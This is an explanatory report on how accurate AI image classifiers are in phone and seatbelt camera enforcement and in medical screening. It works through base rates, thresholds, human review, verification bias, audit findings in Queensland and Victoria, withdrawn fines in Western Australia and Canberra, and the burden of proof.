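# Accuracy and human review of AI image classifiers in traffic enforcement and medical imaging

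## How image classifiers err, and where people check them

An image classifier is software that assigns an image to a category, such as "phone in hand" or "signs of disease". Police forces and transport agencies use classifiers to pick out possible offenders from photographs of everyone who drives past a camera. Hospitals and screening programmes use them to pick out people who may be ill from mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Most of these images show no offence or disease. People whose images are picked out may be fined or called back for a biopsy. How often this happens to someone who has committed no offence or doesn't have the disease depends on the quality of the software, how rare the offence or disease is, the threshold set for flagging an image, and which images people check.

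### From image to flag

A modern classifier is usually a neural network, a program trained on many images that people have already labelled. For each new image, the network computes one number per category, and a standard formula converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A photograph of a driver might score 0.83 for "phone in hand" and 0.17 for "no phone". Somebody has to choose a rule for turning these scores into decisions, usually a threshold. If the score for "phone in hand" exceeds the threshold, the software flags the image as a suspected offence.

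A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance that the driver is holding a phone only if the network is calibrated, meaning that 83% of the images it scores 0.83 really do show a phone. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* that deep networks tend not to be calibrated after training. Of 53 research papers that used the same collections of medical images as they did, they found only one that mentioned recalibrating the scores. Roughly three quarters reported no decision rule, which presumably means that the researchers took the category with the highest score. With two categories, that is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, whatever the consequences of an error.

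### Four measures and a worked example

Comparing the flags with the truth sorts the images into four groups. True positives (TP) are flagged images that do show the offence or disease, and false positives (FP) are flagged images that don't. False negatives (FN) are the cases that the software missed, and true negatives (TN) are the harmless images that it left alone. "The truth" here means a reference standard, an independent judgement or test such as a biopsy. Then:

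$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{TP+FN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of harmless images that it correctly leaves unflagged. The base rate (doctors say "prevalence") is how common the offence or disease is among all the images. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, and it follows from the other three. Writing $p$ for the base rate:

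$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

Suppose 1,000,000 drivers pass a camera and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are offending. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 4,500 of the offenders and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000 drivers, or 9,950 people. So only 4,500 of the 14,450 flagged drivers, or 31%, are offending.

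On a road where 20% of drivers offend, the same classifier would produce 180,000 true flags and 8,000 false ones, so about 96% of its flags would be right.

The 0.5% is realistic. VAGO's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), an audit by the Auditor-General of the Australian state of Victoria, includes a government figure of 0.47% for non-compliance with phone and seatbelt laws from July to September 2025. At rates like this, overall accuracy (the share of all images the software gets right) is close to useless as a measure. Software that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99.5% of drivers, compared with 98.96% for the classifier above.

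*Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of software for detecting high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, calls the same problem the "prevalence trap". The review gives the example of a classifier with 90% specificity and a disease that affects fewer than 1% of the people screened, and puts the result at ten false positives for each true one. The ratio is about ten to one at exactly 1% if the classifier misses no cases, and it rises as the disease gets rarer.

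All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. That's a reasonable first approximation, but patients and equipment usually differ between populations too. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) includes a similar calculation for cancer prevalences from 5% to 70%, with an explicit warning that it accounts only for changes in prevalence and not for those other differences.

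Decision thresholds also work less well when the mix of categories changes. Godau and colleagues trained networks on 30 medical tasks and tuned the thresholds on test images with equal numbers in each category. They then removed images from a new set until the most common category was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The tuned thresholds were no longer the best, and the networks' accuracy without tuning differed from the earlier measurement by up to 18 percentage points. The imbalance is much greater for a traffic camera when only one driver in 200 is an offender.

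### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) published the full trade-off for one system. They ran Mirai, an open-source network that scores the risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 past mammograms, of which 864 (0.76%) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. They then worked out what would have happened if radiologists had read only the mammograms that scored above a given threshold. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

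| Threshold | Mammograms passed to a radiologist | Cancers among them | Cancers left unread | Share of passed mammograms with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73,102 | 815 | 49 | 1.1% |
| 0.20 | 29,009 | 641 | 223 | 2.2% |
| 0.50 | 6,723 | 389 | 475 | 5.8% |
| 0.80 | 320 | 97 | 767 | 30.3% |

To make Mirai's flags right about as often as in the traffic example, a clinic would have to leave 767 of the 864 cancers unread. (Not every unread cancer is an extra loss. At the 0.20 threshold, radiologists had themselves failed to recall 82 of the 223.)

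Bernstein and colleagues describe 0.20 as the mathematically optimal threshold because it maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This sum gives a percentage point of each equal weight. One point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers here, and one point of specificity is about 1,130 healthy mammograms, so the sum treats one unread cancer as being as bad as 131 needless readings. Someone who considers an unread cancer worse than that should choose a lower threshold. Moving from 0.20 to 0.05 catches 174 more cancers and requires 44,093 more readings, or about 250 per cancer. Whether that is worthwhile is not a statistical question, and Bernstein and colleagues don't recommend either threshold.

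There is a neat way to make the price explicit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* has the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at his cut-off are 20 to 80. In general, if $p_t$ is the probability at which it becomes worth acting,

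$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{\text{harm of a false alarm}}{\text{harm of a miss}}$$

With fines, a false alarm is worse than a miss. A missed offender may well pass another camera the next week, but a false alarm can bring an innocent driver a heavy penalty. Ta Nea's *Τα πρώτα προβλήματα με τις κλήσεις από τις «έξυπνες» κάμερες* (2026) quotes an Athens driver who faced a €350 fine and a month without his licence over a seatbelt that he says he was wearing. Anyone who thinks fining an innocent driver is ten times worse than letting an offender go should want at least a 10/11 (about 91%) probability of an offence before issuing a fine. In the traffic example, the probability for a flagged driver is 31%. Raising it to 95% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.98%. Without that specificity, someone has to check the flags before the fines go out.

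### Where people look

The obvious approach for traffic cameras is to have staff check every flag, which lets the operator set a low threshold and rely on staff to reject false flags. Victoria does this on a large scale. Its software sends 147 of every 1,000 vehicles for review, and police issue fines for 6 of them.

The benefit of human review depends on how accurate the reviewers are. In the worked example, reviewers who confirm 98% of the true flags and reject 95% of the false ones would approve 4,410 correct fines and about 500 wrong ones, so one fined driver in ten would still be innocent. If they rejected 99% of the false flags, about one in 45 would be. If they approved every flag, only 31% of the fines would be correct, the same as with no review. Approving every flag is the extreme form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts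 it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, states in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design and shouldn't be used until someone fixes it. Read literally, this would rule out almost any classifier that searches for something rare, because most of its flags will be wrong even if the software is very good. It seems more sensible as a rule against using reviewers to make up for faults that the designers could have removed.

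In medicine, a person can also read images alongside the software. In many countries, two people read each mammogram and a panel settles disagreements. Software can replace one of the two readers, and a person still sees every image, whether or not the software flags it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this arrangement for five British screening services using Google's mammography system. Human readings before the panel stage fell by 46%, but the panel's readings rose by 60%, which offset some of the saved work.

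Having clinicians read only the images that the software passes on saves more work. Bernstein and colleagues' table uses this arrangement, which amounts to autonomous reading for images below the threshold, since the software's result stands without a clinician having looked. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed something similar, with software handling the images it classifies with high confidence and clinicians handling the rest, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. This is very close to checking every flag in traffic enforcement, because in both arrangements nobody looks at the images that the software leaves out. But a miss can do more harm in medicine, because a patient whose image nobody reads may go home with an undetected cancer, while a driver loses nothing when an offence goes unnoticed.

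The last human check comes after the decision, if someone appeals. An Australian driver who disputes a camera fine can take it to court, where the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the image shows a phone, as the traffic lawyer Avinash Singh explains in WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*. In Greece, Ta Nea reported that 17 (1.4%) of the first 1,219 fines from eight pilot cameras were under re-examination in May 2026. The error rate could be higher or lower than that, because some of the 17 fines may be correct and some people pay wrong fines without complaint.

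### The misses that nobody counts

Neither checking flagged images nor hearing appeals reveals false negatives, since reviewers see only the images that were flagged and drivers appeal only the fines they receive. This is a problem for measurement as well as enforcement, because calculating sensitivity requires the number of false negatives.

Researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example. A clinic screens 500 people, and 100 have abnormal images. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have the disease. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have the disease. Counting only the people with biopsies, the imaging caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the 40 are typical of the 400, about 50 people with normal images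 have the disease, compared with about 67 with abnormal images, and the sensitivity is about 57%. The 40 probably weren't typical, since doctors had some reason to biopsy them, so the true sensitivity is likely somewhere in between. If the clinic had biopsied nobody with a normal image, it would have recorded a sensitivity of 100%.

The Victorian Government's *Driver compliance rates* compares the number of fines with the number of vehicles that pass a camera, so it counts an offender whom the software misses as a compliant driver. In the worked example, with perfect reviewers, the official offence rate would be 0.45% when the actual rate is 0.5%.

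The remedy is to check some of the unflagged images. The EDPS checklist recommends auditing a fixed sample of decisions, such as 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. In the example, 500 offenders remain among the 985,550 unflagged images, about one in 2,000, so an auditor would have to check nearly 200,000 images to find 100 of them. Privacy rules can also limit such audits. In Victoria, the operator must delete images within 24 hours if the software rejects them, unless it needs them for monitoring.

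Medicine has an advantage here because missed disease tends to show up later. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months after a mammogram. Google's system had a sensitivity of 91% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time. Its sensitivity was 54% when they also counted the cancers that surfaced during the 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Some of those later cancers may have been impossible to see on the original images, so 54% arguably understates the system's sensitivity. A sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without its reference standard and length of follow-up.

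### Misreadings, wrong settings and unproven conclusions

The most familiar error is misreading the image, such as mistaking another object for a phone or missing a tumour. Singh says he has seen cameras flag wallets, glasses cases and battery packs. A second look at the same picture can catch such errors if the picture is clear enough.

Other errors come from wrong settings or data around the classifier. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently in two London screening services, they had set its threshold using mammograms from about 2016. At one service it flagged 11.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. After they changed the threshold but not the network, the system flagged 6.7% over the following weeks. The best threshold can also depend on the make of scanner. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, it was 16 for a Philips machine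 and 37 for a Siemens one. Giving each device its own threshold cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the system still found about as many cancers.

In traffic enforcement, the faulty setting may be a location, a clock or a list of exemptions. BGR's *AI Traffic Cameras Are Watching Your Every Move* reports that New York's transit authority blamed incorrect programming for about 3,800 wrong tickets, most of them issued to legally parked vehicles. A reviewer who sees only the photograph would have difficulty catching these errors, because a legally parked car can look exactly like an illegally parked one.

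Finally, a correct reading of an image may not prove the legal or medical conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Woman Had Phone Face-Down on Her Lap While Driving* describes a fine of AUD 1,251 in Queensland. Nobody disputed what the photograph showed. A phone resting on the driver's body is an offence in Queensland, but not in many other places. *AI Traffic Cameras Become Central To Broader Road Safety Plans*, by the law firm B P Collins, explains that the English offence requires "holding and using" a device that can send or receive data, and that the prosecution must prove those elements if the driver contests the case. Similarly, a suspicious patch on a mammogram can be real but benign. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists working without the software recalled women after 9,892 mammograms, and 716 of those women had cancer.

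Reviewers need more time to judge whether an image shows an infraction than to confirm that it shows a person driving, according to EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). A few seconds may be enough to see that a driver is holding a phone, but deciding whether the driver was using it may require evidence that isn't in the photograph.

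## Phone and seatbelt cameras in Australia

Queensland and Victoria both use software to detect drivers holding phones and people not wearing a seatbelt properly. In both states, people review every flagged image before anyone is fined, and state auditors have published how many images pass each check. Western Australia and Canberra use similar cameras, and there have since been problems with thousands of fines there, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how accurately the software classifies images.

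### Queensland: from camera to fine

Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads hires a private vendor, which owns and manages the cameras and software. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes what happens to a photograph. The software first checks it for possible phone and seatbelt offences. If the software flags one, the system crops the image to hide irrelevant details and protect people's identities, and a person at the vendor looks at it. If that person thinks there may be an offence, the vendor refers the case to the Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury, where two people review it and decide whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest the fine in court.

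In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million (1.3%) to the vendor's staff. The staff rejected about 95% of these and referred the remaining 137,000 to the revenue office, which rejected about 17% of those and issued 114,000 fines.

Reviewers who discard 19 of every 20 flags clearly aren't just accepting the software's output, but we can't tell from the rejection rate how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. The counts would be the same whether the revenue office caught nearly all of the vendor's mistakes or only half of them.

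The transport department also checks every week that the software's results agree with human assessments and meet an accuracy standard. Every quarter, it reviews performance indicators with the vendor. The audit does not give the accuracy standard or the results of the weekly checks.

### Victoria's two-person rule

In Victoria, the contractor Jenoptik Australia operates the cameras, which stand on trailers and move between sites on a monthly roster set by the police. According to VAGO, an image goes through these steps:

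1. Jenoptik's software scans the images of each vehicle and rejects those in which it finds no offence.
2. A member of Jenoptik's staff does an initial check of each flagged image.
3. A Jenoptik team leader checks that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera was in the right location.
4. Two members of staff verify the image independently, and both must agree on the outcome. If they disagree, a team leader decides. If the two of them or the team leader can't tell whether there was an offence, the image goes to the police.
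5. Victoria Police make the final decision and issue any fine.

The session check is a sensible addition because it can catch location errors that the photograph doesn't show. Staff can also reject an image when they aren't sure what it shows. Jenoptik gave the auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of something that could be mistaken for a phone. Jenoptik sends doubtful images to the police, meets with them to review those images, and uses their decisions to improve its procedures.

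The two-person rule could make a very large difference. Of every 1,000 vehicles, the software flags 147, and about 140 of these never reach the police. Suppose all 140 are harmless and a single reviewer wrongly approves 1% of them. That would be 1.4 innocent drivers per 1,000 vehicles, which is a lot when police issue only 6 fines per 1,000. If a second reviewer also approves 1% of harmless images, and the two make their mistakes on unrelated images, both will approve only 0.014 per 1,000, or about one for every 400 fines. (This leaves out the initial check and the police, who should catch some of the rest.)

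The factor of 100 assumes that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated. The reviewers work separately, but they look at the same picture, and a wallet that looks like a phone to one will often look like a phone to the other. If the second reviewer approves half of the images that the first wrongly approved, the rule cuts the errors only by a factor of 2. Jenoptik could estimate the true factor by giving both reviewers images of known objects, but the audit has no record of such a test.

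In Queensland, one person at the vendor looks at the image first, and then two officials at the revenue office check it. The Queensland Audit Office doesn't say whether the two officials decide independently or what happens if they disagree. If the second official can see the first one's decision, the second check is probably less useful.

### Four fines for every hundred flags

From July 2023 to September 2025, Victoria's phone and seatbelt cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles, and police issued 188,493 fines.

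| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed by software | 208.4 million assessments | 1,000 vehicles |
| Flagged and passed to the contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 147 |
| Passed to the revenue office or police | 137,000 | 7 |
| Fines | 114,000 | 6 |
| Fines as a share of flags | 4.2% | 4.1% |

In both states, only about 4% of flags became fines. This is only a rough measure of the software's positive predictive value, because staff reject unclear images even if the driver was holding a phone. Still, it suggests that the great majority of flags were wrong or unusable, and that both systems would be indefensible without human review. In the previous section's worked example, 31% of flags were right, so the real cameras depend on their reviewers even more than the hypothetical one does.

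The agreement between the two states' figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because the states count different things. Victoria counts vehicles at the first stage and images at the next. Queensland counts assessments, and its software can make more than one assessment from a single photograph of a vehicle. One Queensland driver could therefore account for several of the 208.4 million assessments, and possibly for more than one of the 2.7 million flags. The Queensland fines also include some that officials later withdrew.

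The counting problem is much worse further up the table. Victoria appears to flag and fine shares about 11 times as large as Queensland's (14.7% against 1.3% flagged, and 0.60% against 0.055% fined). If Queensland's software made about 11 assessments per vehicle, the two states' rates per vehicle would be almost identical. If it made two, Victoria's would be over five times as high. The Queensland Audit Office doesn't give the number of assessments per vehicle, so these figures can't show whether one state has better software or worse drivers.

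The Queensland auditors explain the many useless flags by saying that a large volume of review lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. A low threshold also catches more offenders, but it takes more of the reviewers' time. Victoria's rate works out at about 4.6 million flagged images in 27 months, or some 5,600 a day. VAGO says that better software would reduce this work, but it doesn't discuss how many offenders the state would be willing to miss in exchange.

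### What the auditors found missing

VAGO concluded that Victoria's process for verifying images and issuing fines is "working as intended". It praised the independent checks, the treatment of doubtful images and the help supervisors give police staff. It also noted that the police have a reason to be careful, because they bear the cost and risk of going to court if a driver contests a fine.

This finding is about the process. The audit doesn't give an error rate for the fines, and its other findings make it hard to work one out. Victoria's Department of Justice and Community Safety, which runs the programme, holds Jenoptik to 21 performance indicators. Eight cover the accuracy of the cameras, software and reviewers. For example, the cameras must produce a clear and usable image of at least 95% of passing cars. The department checks some of the 21 indicators by sampling Jenoptik's data, but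 for others it relies on Jenoptik's self-reported figures without verifying them. VAGO recommended independent verification of these figures, and the department accepted the recommendation.

The department also couldn't be certain which software version the cameras were running until it approved a new one in December 2025. It has a separate company test proposed changes, and it had approved one in March 2024. Jenoptik tried that change on two cameras, but the department has no records of what happened after May 2024.

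Victoria's official offence rate fell from 0.69% in mid-2023 to 0.47% in mid-2025. The rate leaves out offenders whom the software misses, so a less sensitive version of the software would lower it even if people's behaviour didn't change. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is hard to rule out without records of which version was in use. In surveys, the share of Victorian drivers and passengers who reported using a mobile phone was 52% in both 2022 and 2024.

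Since September 2024, Queensland policy has required departments to assess the ethical risks of each AI system they use. The state's auditors found that the transport department still hadn't done a full assessment for its cameras a year later. It had relied mainly on privacy assessments done before the policy took effect. Those assessments covered privacy, data security, discrimination and accountability, but the auditors concluded that without a full assessment the department didn't know whether it had identified all the risks.

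The auditors approved of the human review and the weekly checks, and they didn't report any wrongful fines, so their findings aren't evidence that Queensland's cameras are inaccurate. A full assessment would require the department to consider questions that the weekly checks don't cover, such as how easily an innocent driver can contest a fine.

### Deleting the evidence of accuracy

Victoria's cameras photograph the inside of millions of cars, and more than 99% of them lead to no fine. State regulations therefore require images that don't show an offence to be deleted within 24 hours if the software rejects them, or within 30 days if a reviewer rejects them later. The department and Jenoptik may keep images for up to six months if they need them for monitoring.

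A test of accuracy needs these images to count the offenders the software misses and to measure how often it flags innocent drivers.

Six months is probably enough for a single measurement. The cameras photograph about 7 million vehicles in that time, and in the earlier example an auditor would need fewer than 200,000 unflagged images to find 100 missed offenders. The audit is likely to be limited by labour before it is limited by the number of images.

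Comparing one version of the software with the next is much harder. The natural method is to run both versions on the same images, which people have already classified. But 21 months passed between the software change of March 2024 and the new version of December 2025, and any images showing no offence from the first test should have been gone long before the second. The department could keep a permanent collection of images that do show offences, but testing on those wouldn't reveal whether a new version flags more innocent people.

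VAGO reported that the department had already breached privacy rules on how long it can keep images. In 2025 the department kept some images for more than six months while it assessed the software's accuracy, and its written procedure allowed it to keep images indefinitely if it was using them to improve the software. It told VAGO that it kept the accuracy images because VAGO had requested information for another audit, about revenue from fines. Separately, Jenoptik's backup system had been archiving images for seven years, but stopped in February 2026.

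VAGO recommended that the department follow the regulations, and the department has since deleted the images. This resolves the privacy problem but not the problem of testing the software. The legislature could allow a small permanent test collection, perhaps with faces cropped out, but someone would have to decide that better evidence about the software justifies keeping pictures of people who did nothing wrong.

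### Withdrawn fines in Western Australia

Western Australia's cameras began generating fines in October 2025. Six months later, Aaron Bunch reported in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that the state had issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines, worth over AUD 29 million. Drivers had challenged 3,381 of them, and the transport department had withdrawn about 2,050, or around 60% of the challenged fines and just under 4% of the total. WhichCar later reported that about 5,700 of more than 81,000 fines had been overturned, or 7%.

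The known reasons for the withdrawals suggest a problem other than accuracy, although Lam Giang presents the withdrawals as an accuracy problem in *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* ("Thousands of drivers wrongly fined by AI cameras").

The best-documented reason is legal. A driver in Western Australia can be liable when a passenger isn't wearing a seatbelt properly. WhichCar reports that police dropped hundreds of these fines because they had trouble proving that the driver knew about the passenger's belt. Police commissioner Col Blanch said there was "no reasonable prospect" of conviction in such cases, and that prosecutors drop the fine when a driver offers a reasonable defence. The software may have classified the belt correctly, but a photograph of a child with the belt under one arm doesn't show whether the driver had noticed.

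The state withdrew some of the other fines out of leniency, though the drivers may well have committed every offence. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, said the state had waived fines for people caught several times in quick succession, because they hadn't known about the cameras, according to CarExpert's *State waives over 1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*.

Then there are cases in which the picture is accurate but catches an untypical moment. In 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group complains about fines for passengers who were handing a dummy to a baby, picking something up from the floor or briefly letting the sash slip from the shoulder. A police officer at the roadside could watch for a few more seconds or give a warning. A camera records an instant, and more accurate software would flag these people just as reliably.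 (Taylor also contrasts the roughly 85,000 fines with a seatbelt compliance rate of 98%, but there's no conflict between the two. If 2% of people offend, 85,000 fines require only about 4 million passing vehicles.)

Lam Giang reports that Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker, risked losing her licence after cameras recorded a passenger with a neurological disorder without a seatbelt. Officials cancelled three of her four fines, but the review took more than two months instead of the promised six weeks.

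None of the totals separates misreadings from legal problems and leniency, so the number of misreadings is unknown, though some indirect evidence suggests it is fairly small. According to WhichCar, the transport department told The West Australian that an official assesses every image before a fine is sent, and again if the driver asks for a review. If officials cancel 60% of the fines after assessing the same image again, either the first assessment was very poor or something other than the image changed their minds. The most likely reason is the driver's explanation, which can include facts the photograph doesn't show, such as what the passenger was doing a second earlier.

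A change in policy also explains the growth in withdrawals more easily than a decline in the software's performance. Between the two counts, the state issued about 28,000 more fines and cancelled about 3,650 more. These cancellations equalled 13% of the new fines, compared with 4% in the first six months. Delay accounts for part of the increase, since many of the later cancellations must concern earlier fines, but the ratio would also rise if prosecutors had decided to stop fighting passenger cases.

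Fines involving passengers are also common in New South Wales. In the first year of seatbelt camera enforcement there, 88% of the camera fines were for wearing a belt incorrectly, and nearly two-thirds of those concerned passengers, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*. These passenger cases made up over half of all the fines. If courts outside Western Australia also require proof of what the driver knew, a large share of seatbelt enforcement could be at risk, however good the images are.

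### One missing word in Canberra

Canberra's problem was legal and did not involve the photographs. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains the city, began using its cameras for seatbelt offences in November 2025. The legal instrument authorising the cameras covered drivers using phones, but nobody had updated it to include seatbelts. By the time Access Canberra, the responsible agency, noticed the omission, about 13,000 fines were in doubt. The agency stopped issuing seatbelt fines, had the instrument corrected and started again, WhichCar reports.

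The agency's head, Josh Rynehart, said the question was "whether the evidence would be admissible in court, not whether the evidence is correct". He seems right that the omission gives no reason to think any of the 13,000 people were wearing their belts, but it also doesn't show that all of them were unbelted. As with a lapse in type approval, the official certification of a measuring device, the authorities can lose the use of good evidence along with bad.

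About 6,500 drivers had already paid. Access Canberra treats their cases as settled, and the demerit points stay on their licences. The other drivers can dispute the fine or ask the agency to withdraw it. A driver who paid promptly can therefore end up worse off than one who didn't, even if the photographic evidence and the legal defect are the same in both cases.

Tiền Phong's *Hủy hơn 8.000 vé phạt nguội vì sai quy trình vận hành* reports that South Australian police withdrew 8,383 unpaid fines from mobile speed cameras because they hadn't tested the cameras at the times an updated rule required. More than 70,000 people who had paid got no refund. These police, too, maintained that their cameras had worked properly throughout.

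New South Wales has a rule that covers part of the gap. Under section 139A of the state's *Road Transport Act 2013*, a prosecutor can use a photograph to prove a phone or seatbelt offence by the driver even if the camera lacked approval for that type of offence. The photograph must also be evidence of another offence, such as one the camera is approved to detect. A speed camera's picture of a speeding driver holding a phone would qualify. In Canberra, a rule like this would have helped only with photographs that also showed another offence, such as phone use, and most drivers without a seatbelt presumably weren't also using a phone.

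### Is the object presumed to be a phone?

Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, pointed out in a document published by the NSW Parliament that police who stop a driver can inspect the object in the driver's hand. A reviewer looking at a photograph can't, so before New South Wales introduced its phone cameras, the government proposed shifting the burden of proof.

NSW Parliament's *Road Transport Amendment (Mobile Phone Detection) Bill 2019* would have added section 139B to the Road Transport Act. If a photograph from an approved camera showed a driver holding an object, the court would presume that the object was a phone unless the driver satisfied the court that it was something else. The MP Felicity Wilson explained in *Legislation Review Committee* that the standard of proof would be the balance of probabilities, so the driver would have to show that the object probably wasn't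 a phone.

Suppose a magistrate looks at a blurry picture, hears the driver's story about a wallet, and thinks there's a 30% chance that it's true. Under the ordinary criminal standard, the magistrate should acquit, because a 30% chance of innocence is surely a reasonable doubt. Under the proposed presumption, the magistrate would convict, because the driver would have to show that the story is more than 50% likely to be true. The change would hurt drivers with ambiguous photographs, which the software and its reviewers are also most likely to get wrong.

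The government defended the presumption on practical grounds. Police issued about 37,500 phone fines in 2018. carsales reported an estimate that the cameras would photograph 135 million vehicles a year and lead to almost 2.5 million fines. It warned of chaos in the courts if drivers challenged them. In the upper house, the opposition supported the bill but asked whether the government had enough evidence to justify reversing the burden of proof, and the Greens wanted to remove the reversal. The House in Review's *In the House Wednesday 20 November 2019* (2019) records that the government rejected the amendments. The house approved the bill in principle and postponed the detailed debate until the following year.

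The presumption doesn't seem to have become law. The October 2024 table of provisions for the New South Wales Act has no section between 139A and 140, and the official list of laws that had amended the Act by 21 November 2024 doesn't include the 2019 bill.

Lawyers' websites are unreliable on this point. In *How do you defend a penalty notice from a mobile phone detection camera?*, Avinash Singh writes that 2019 amendments created the presumption, and that it applies even to an object resting on the driver's body. This seems inconsistent with the Act, and with Singh's own comment to WhichCar that a lawyer can argue that the prosecution hasn't proved the object is a phone. *How to contest a mobile phone fine offence*, another page from his firm, Astor Legal, treats whether the object is a phone as a question of fact for the magistrate.

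Under the Act as it stood in late 2024, a New South Wales driver who claimed the object was a wallet needed only to raise a reasonable doubt, not to prove the claim. But the driver had to give the court some basis for that doubt. Astor Legal warns that merely saying the object was something else isn't enough, and that a driver who gives evidence will face cross-examination.

The New South Wales Act makes it easier to prove that the camera was working. Under section 140, the prosecution doesn't need separate evidence of a device's accuracy and reliability if it produces a certificate. Section 141 has special rules for drivers who want to dispute how a device operated. The certificate covers only the equipment, so it can't settle whether the object in a driver's hand is a phone.

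ACT Hansard (2021) records a bill that put the burden of proof on the driver for phone offences detected by cameras, much as New South Wales had proposed. Queensland's presumption is narrower. Under section 120E of the *Transport Operations (Road Use Management) Act 1995*, the court presumes that the vehicle in the image was moving, or stationary but not parked, unless someone proves otherwise. A still photograph can't easily show movement, and a driver who was parked has a fair chance of knowing where and when.

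### What an overturn rate measures

Whitby defended the cameras by arguing that the vast majority of fines in Western Australia were accurate because officials had cancelled less than 4% of them. Critics could equally cite the 60% of challenges that succeeded. Although both figures are correct, neither is an error rate.

The 4% is the product of two other figures. Drivers challenged 6.4% of the fines, and officials cancelled about 61% of those:

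$$0.064 \times 0.61 \approx 0.039$$

If twice as many drivers had objected with equally good cases, the overturn rate would have been nearly 8% for the same photographs and fines. Whitby's argument holds only if the other 94% of drivers stayed silent because they were guilty. Many surely were, since a fine of AUD 550 plus demerit points would often have led drivers who knew it was wrong to object. But a driver may not know, because few people remember whether a passenger's belt was under an arm at a particular second some weeks ago. Some drivers will also pay to avoid a two-month dispute.

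The 60% success rate is biased in the opposite direction, because people with a good defence are more likely to ask for a review. It is therefore a poor guide to the other fines. No one has suggested that about 32,000 of the 53,000 fines were wrongly issued, which is what applying the rate to all of them would imply.

A low overturn rate can be misleading. In Canberra, drivers had contested 20 seatbelt fines in court and lost every time before it emerged that all of the roughly 13,000 fines had the same legal defect. In South Australia, police cancelled about a tenth of the affected speeding fines, and that fraction depended on who had already paid.

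The overturn rate also depends on the rules of evidence. If New South Wales had adopted its proposed presumption, drivers would have found it harder to win with the same photographs, and the overturn rate would probably have been lower even if the software and its reviewers were no more accurate. Comparing overturn rates between states is therefore close to meaningless unless the burden of proof is the same.

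To measure misreadings, an agency could take a random sample of the fines it has issued, including those drivers paid without complaint, and have the images reviewed again by people who don't know the original decision. It could also record why each fine was withdrawn, to separate misread images, such as a wallet mistaken for a phone, from other cases, such as a driver who couldn't see the back seat. Queensland's weekly audits are a step in this direction, but they compare the software with human assessments, so if both mistake a wallet for a phone, the audit counts that as agreement.

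## Phone and seatbelt cameras in Greece, the Netherlands and Germany

In May 2026, senior Greek police officers told Ta Nea that up to 90–95% of the offences recorded by new AI cameras in Athens were wrong or otherwise problematic. At about the same time, the police announced that 2% of the fines had been successfully contested. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of the software's flags before the police check them, and the second is a share of the fines issued after that check.

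The Dutch and German cases involve Monocam, a camera system used to detect drivers holding phones. The Dutch dispute was about what one photograph showed, while the German one was about whether the police could film every passing driver.

### Eight cameras and too few officers

Greece's Ministry of Digital Governance installed eight cameras at busy points around Athens in December 2025. Together they cover red-light, speeding, phone, seatbelt and helmet offences. Ta Nea reported that the cameras stopped producing fines within days of starting normal operation in January, because a person had to verify each offence and the police were short of staff. The authorities said that a new digital platform would let them issue fines quickly and with minimal human intervention.

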